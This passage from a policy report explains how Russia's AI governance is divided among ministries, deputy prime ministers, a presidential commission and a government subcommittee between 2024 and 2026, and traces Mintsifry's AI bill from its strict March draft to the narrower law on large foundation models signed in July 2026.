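| Supervising the federal project | Chernyshenko | Chernyshenko, after a period under Grigorenko | 2020 passport; distribution of duties of 30 October 2026 |
| Running the federal project | Ministry of Economic Development | Mintsifry | 2020 passport; transfer reported for 2024 |
| Managing the roadmap | Ministry of Economic Development, with Sber | Mintsifry, with overall coordination by Manturov as of December 2024 | Prime minister's order in force from 1 September 2024 |
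| Funding and steering research | Ministry of Economic Development and the science ministry, among others | Ministry of Economic Development, through SAPFIR, for the research centres | 2020 passport; competition of 2025 within the federal project |
| Drafting rules | Ministry of Economic Development, for the project's timetable of legal acts | Mintsifry for large foundation models; no single ministry for other AI | Resolution No. 1461, amending No. 418 |
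| Coordinating adoption | Ministry of Economic Development, with no budget for it | Mintsifry for advice on large foundation models; the 2026 subcommittee across government | Resolution No. 1461; order No. 435-r |
| Experimental legal regimes | Probably the Ministry of Economic Development | Probably the Ministry of Economic Development | Law No. 258-FZ, amended by No. 211-FZ |

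## Grigorenko's supervision and the disputes over AI policy

Dmitry Grigorenko, who was also the government's chief of staff, was the deputy prime minister with the most influence over AI from 2024 until October 2026. He took over only some of Dmitry Chernyshenko's duties. When Mishustin divided duties among his deputies in May 2024, Chernyshenko kept support for AI research and the training of AI specialists, according to Interfax's *Russian PM divides duties between his deputies* (2024). His authority over Mintsifry covered only mass communications and the media, so another deputy must have received the rest of the ministry's work. Later appointments suggest that it was Grigorenko.

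The deputy prime ministers' duties were split in much the same way as the ministries'. Chernyshenko was responsible for research, which stayed with the Ministry of Economic Development. *HSE’S Achievements in AI Presented at AIJ* describes a session on the AI research centres that he led at Sber's AI Journey conference. Grigorenko was responsible for the roadmap and the federal project, which went to Mintsifry. If the two ministries had disagreed about a research centre's targets, each could have turned to a different deputy prime minister, and Mishustin might have had to decide.

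In December 2024 Mishustin also divided responsibility for the high-technology fields and their agreements of intent. Interfax reported that Grigorenko received AI and five other fields, including quantum computing and mobile networks. First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov was to coordinate all the fields and directly supervise space systems and new materials. Manturov could presumably intervene if the AI roadmap clashed with another field's, but Grigorenko was responsible for supervising the AI roadmap and the agreement with Sber.

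This arrangement ended in October 2026, when Grigorenko left the government and Chernyshenko took over all AI policy. Disputes between the ministries over AI should now be easier to settle because one deputy prime minister supervises the subject.

### The AI Development Centre and the 2026 subcommittee

In June 2025 the government decided to create the AI Development Centre, a federal project office at its Analytical Centre, and assigned Grigorenko to oversee it. Every federal agency and region already had a digital transformation programme that included AI tasks. Grigorenko's office argued that this work needed coordination, according to Interfax's *Russia setting up Artificial Intelligence Development Center* (2025). The centre was to find AI tools that had proved effective and safe somewhere in Russia and spread them to other agencies and regions. Its other tasks included expert support,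 international cooperation and the regulation of AI security.

Five months later, at AI Journey on 19 November 2025, Putin said that the government had created an analytical centre, formally under Mintsifry, but that it lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry. KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025) paraphrases these remarks. He probably meant the AI Development Centre, although Interfax's account puts that centre under Grigorenko and does not mention Mintsifry. Putin told the government and the Presidential Administration to create a headquarters that could set tasks and make sure agencies carried them out. The same day he attended a 90-minute briefing on AI at Sber's head office, according to Interfax's *Putin receives detailed information about AI development in Russia, world* (2025).

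The result was a presidential commission with a government subcommittee below it. Putin established the commission in February 2026 and made Grigorenko co-chair with Maxim Oreshkin, a former economy minister who is now a deputy head of the Presidential Administration. Both current ministers, Maksut Shadaev of Mintsifry and Maxim Reshetnikov of the Ministry of Economic Development, are members. So are Sber's Herman Gref, the finance and defence ministers and the head of the FSB, according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026).

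The commission coordinates federal agencies, the central bank and regional authorities, and analyses the risks of AI. According to the decree, as quoted in Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026), the commission's purpose is to make the state more effective at "formulating and implementing" AI policy. That wording covers almost everything the ministries do on AI.

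Mishustin approved the subcommittee's membership on 6 March 2026. The subcommittee chooses priority areas for AI adoption, reconciles the work of federal agencies, develops criteria for Russian AI models, and plans data centres and state support. Shadaev and Reshetnikov are ordinary members, alongside the ministers of health, energy, industry and several other fields. KKMP lists no company among the members, whereas Gref co-chaired the 2019 subcommittee. Sber now sits one level higher, on the presidential commission, where it has less to do with day-to-day decisions.

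Grigorenko also had to enforce numerical targets. In June 2026 he told a commission of the State Council, a body that advises the president, that 20 federal bodies had to meet nearly 200 targets for AI adoption in 13 sectors that year. According to IIS (2026), a Russian institute for the study of the information society, agencies enter their results for each milestone in a federal information system, and the Analytical Centre verifies the entries together with a second expert centre.

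In September the subcommittee considered targets for 2027 to 2030. There are more than 170, covering 16 sectors and 32 agencies, according to Российская газета's *Григоренко: Национальный план по ИИ задает подход к внедрению технологии в РФ* (2026). The average falls from about ten targets per agency to about five, but far more agencies are now responsible for meeting targets.

### What coordination leaves to Mintsifry

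The law on large AI models that Putin signed in July 2026 gives the coordinating role to the government as a whole. Mintsifry's own bill of March 2026 would have made the ministry responsible for AI adoption in public administration, according to KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). Judging by the law firm Firm.One's summary in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), the version parliament passed leaves Mintsifry the same three tasks on large models that Resolution No. 1461 added to its statute in November. This suggests that the resolution was narrow because it copied the law. It is unclear who removed the broader task from the bill between March and July.

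If, for example, the health ministry wants hospitals to use a large model to summarise patient records, the subcommittee can make this a priority, and the ministry then has to meet the target. The AI Development Centre can recommend a system that already works in one region. Mintsifry can advise on the model and propose changes to rules that hinder its use, but it cannot order the hospitals to do anything or decide whether the target has been met. The Analytical Centre checks the results that the health ministry reports.

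Mintsifry has the advantage of staff to write rules and a federal project to run. The subcommittee consists of ministers and officials with other work to do, so it will depend on others for drafts, most likely Mintsifry in the case of large models.

Some of the tasks overlap almost word for word. The AI Development Centre and Mintsifry are both supposed to give state bodies methodological support, which in practice means guidance on how to use AI. The subcommittee and Mintsifry both work on state support for developers. An agency that gets conflicting advice from the centre and the ministry would have to ask the subcommittee, or Chernyshenko, which to follow.

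### Mintsifry's AI bill

In February 2026 Grigorenko's office announced a framework law with "flexible" regulation, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026). The law would focus on areas where AI errors could do serious harm, such as healthcare and the courts, and would not impose mandatory rules on businesses outside critical infrastructure.

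The bill that Mintsifry published on 18 March was much stricter. It covered all AI except in defence, security, law enforcement and emergencies. AI operators would have had to test whether people could use their systems illegally, record incidents and suspend any system that threatened life or property. Services would have had to label AI-generated material. State information systems and important state-owned infrastructure could have used only "trusted" models from an official register, after checks against the requirements of the FSB and the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control.

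The bill also created two categories of Russian model, "sovereign" and "national". Both had to be developed in Russia, by Russian citizens and companies, with Russian data. These categories drew the most criticism in the public discussion, which ran until 15 April and involved more than 150 experts. The state oil company Rosneft called the requirement technically unworkable because there was too little suitable Russian-language data and the computing infrastructure did not exist yet. The Chamber of Commerce and Industry and two business associations said that no model operating in Russia met all the criteria. APKIT, an association of IT companies, could not see how "sovereign" differed from "national". RBC reported these comments, which Meduza summarised in *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs and restrict access*.

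The presidential council on civil legislation also objected to the bill, finding that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A conflict with the Civil Code is harder for Mintsifry to dismiss than a company's complaint about costs, which it could answer by citing security.

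The ministry made concessions in stages. Soluyanov's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by 21 May the draft allowed developers to train on any available data and national models to include open-source software. The draft still covered trusted models, but foreign systems could qualify. The June version had only 13 articles and applied only to large foundation models. It made labelling voluntary and left liability, copyright and data centres to later acts, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"*.

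| Subject | Mintsifry's bill, March 2026 | Law signed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general, with exceptions such as defence | Large foundation models |
| Sovereign models | Russian developers and Russian data | Russian developer, who must be able to reproduce the whole development process; foreign data allowed |
| National models | Same conditions as sovereign models | Russian developer; open-source components allowed, including foreign ones |
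| State systems | Trusted models only | No trusted category; the government may reserve some uses for sovereign or national models |
| Labelling of AI material | Mandatory | Users must be able to add a label, but need not |
| Liability for harm | Divided among developers, operators, service owners and users | Not covered |

The lower house passed the bill on 8 July, and the upper house approved it on 17 July, as Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported. Putin signed it on 26 July. The law took effect on 1 September, but its provisions on sovereign and national models do not take effect until 1 March 2027, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

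The final law is easier on business, but it drops the aim that Grigorenko's office announced in February, because it regulates models by size rather than by the harm they can do. The Gaidar Institute, an economic research institute, points out in *Новые законы в России* (2026) that a bank's credit-scoring system can affect people's property, yet falls outside the law if it is a small specialised model.

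The government still has to decide how a model obtains sovereign or national status, where other models will be barred, and who checks that a model respects "traditional values". The Gaidar Institute warns that the values check could give officials wide discretion and openings for corruption. Mintsifry had a package of documents on large models ready by 27 November 2026, which presumably deals with some of these questions. The government has until March to settle them if it wants developers to know the conditions before the provisions start.

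Stricter rules may also return. Firm.One said in July that work was continuing on more federal laws about the safe use of AI, including Mintsifry's March bill. Denuo, however, treats that bill as an early version of the law that parliament passed. If Firm.One is right, the parts that business opposed have only been postponed.

### What Sber, the AI Alliance and the Ministry of Economic Development wanted

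Sber does not seem to have published an official position on the March bill. The closest thing is the 2025 article by Neznamov and colleagues at the bank, who favour a mixture of legislation, ethical codes and technical standards and present this as Russia's alternative to the European Union's comprehensive AI Act. The law of July 2026 fits that view better than the March bill did. It also suits Sber commercially, because the bank could seek sovereign or national status for its large model, GigaChat, and the government may reserve parts of the public sector for models with that status. Firm.One warns that this protection could draw the competition authority's attention to developers.

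The AI Alliance claimed an important part in drafting the bill but has not said publicly which clauses it asked for or opposed. The claim suggests that it was content with the result, but the alliance made it after the strictest provisions had been removed, so it does not show what the alliance thought of those provisions in March.

The Ministry of Economic Development normally gives an opinion, as part of a regulatory impact assessment, on draft rules that would impose costs on business. The March bill would have imposed many, but no such opinion on it appears to be public. In its 2026 slides on research policy, the ministry, with SAPFIR, raised a narrower concern that proposals to certify every AI model would slow research. That would have been a reason to dislike the bill's compulsory checks, but those applied to models for state systems and infrastructure, and the slides do not mention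 the bill.

### The national plan

Putin ordered the national plan for AI in the same speech in which he asked for a headquarters. The plan was supposed to set out how generative AI would spread through each industry and region. Putin wanted key industries to use AI products by 2030, and the national strategy forecasts that AI will add more than 11 trillion roubles to Russia's GDP by then.

The plan took shape in the 2026 subcommittee under Grigorenko. Working groups of officials and AI companies proposed changes to specific rules and procedures, from access to data to conditions for developers, and the draft includes a section on state support. On 8 October Grigorenko said the plan had about 170 measures, with yearly figures for the results expected from each. News reports, including Vedomosti's *Григоренко: нацплан по внедрению ИИ в России примут до конца месяца* (2026), gave the end of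 October as the deadline. Grigorenko was slightly less definite in the interview itself. Vesti's *Григоренко заявил, что нацплан по внедрению ИИ примут до конца месяца* (2026) quotes him as expecting adoption "within the next month" and saying it had to happen in 2026 because the government was already drawing up budgets for the plan.

The government missed the deadline on either reading. On 24 November Mishustin announced that a draft was ready, according to RIA Novosti's *В России подготовили проект национального плана внедрения ИИ в экономику* (2026). A week later the politician and economist Mikhail Delyagin still called it a draft in *Правительство Мишустина содействует развитию искусственного интеллекта* (2026), and the government has not announced its adoption since. Grigorenko's departure may have contributed to the delay, since the plan lost its main sponsor just before it was due.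 The plan can still meet the outer limit he set, the end of the year.

The plan matters to both ministries because it names the agencies responsible for each measure. Once the government adopts it, an agency will have a specific obligation to the government to adopt AI, whatever Mintsifry advises. On 26 November 2026, again at AI Journey, Putin asked the government for additional measures, including legislation, to encourage investment in sovereign models, as RIA Novosti's *Путин поручил бизнесу предложить возможности для развития суверенного ИИ* (2026) reported. As in 2019, he did not name a ministry.

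### Reported disputes and inferred overlaps

Neither Mintsifry nor the Ministry of Economic Development has publicly accused the other of taking its duties or blocking its work. Russian ministries usually settle their differences privately while negotiating drafts, so the lack of public conflict is weak evidence that these two get along.

The disputes reported by named sources are objections to Mintsifry's AI bill. They are well documented because the objectors put their criticisms in writing and the ministry changed the bill afterwards. None of the objections is about which ministry should be in charge.

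Official comments show some tension over coordination. In November 2025 Putin complained about a centre that he associated with Mintsifry, and his complaint led to new bodies above the ministry. In February 2026 Grigorenko's office described Russia's AI initiatives as "often fragmented or contradictory", without saying whose it meant, and wanted the government to reconcile agencies and business. The research slides also show that the Ministry of Economic Development worries about rules that other bodies write.

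Other possible conflicts can only be inferred from the mandates. The clearest one between the two ministries is over the AI research centres, such as the one HSE University runs on a grant from the Ministry of Economic Development. The ministries could disagree about what the centres should produce, for instance if Mintsifry wanted tools that agencies could use soon and the Ministry of Economic Development wanted publications. The overlap in guidance and support is mainly between Mintsifry and the bodies that Grigorenko oversaw. It may cause more trouble than a dispute over the centres, because agencies will need that guidance to meet their targets from 2027.
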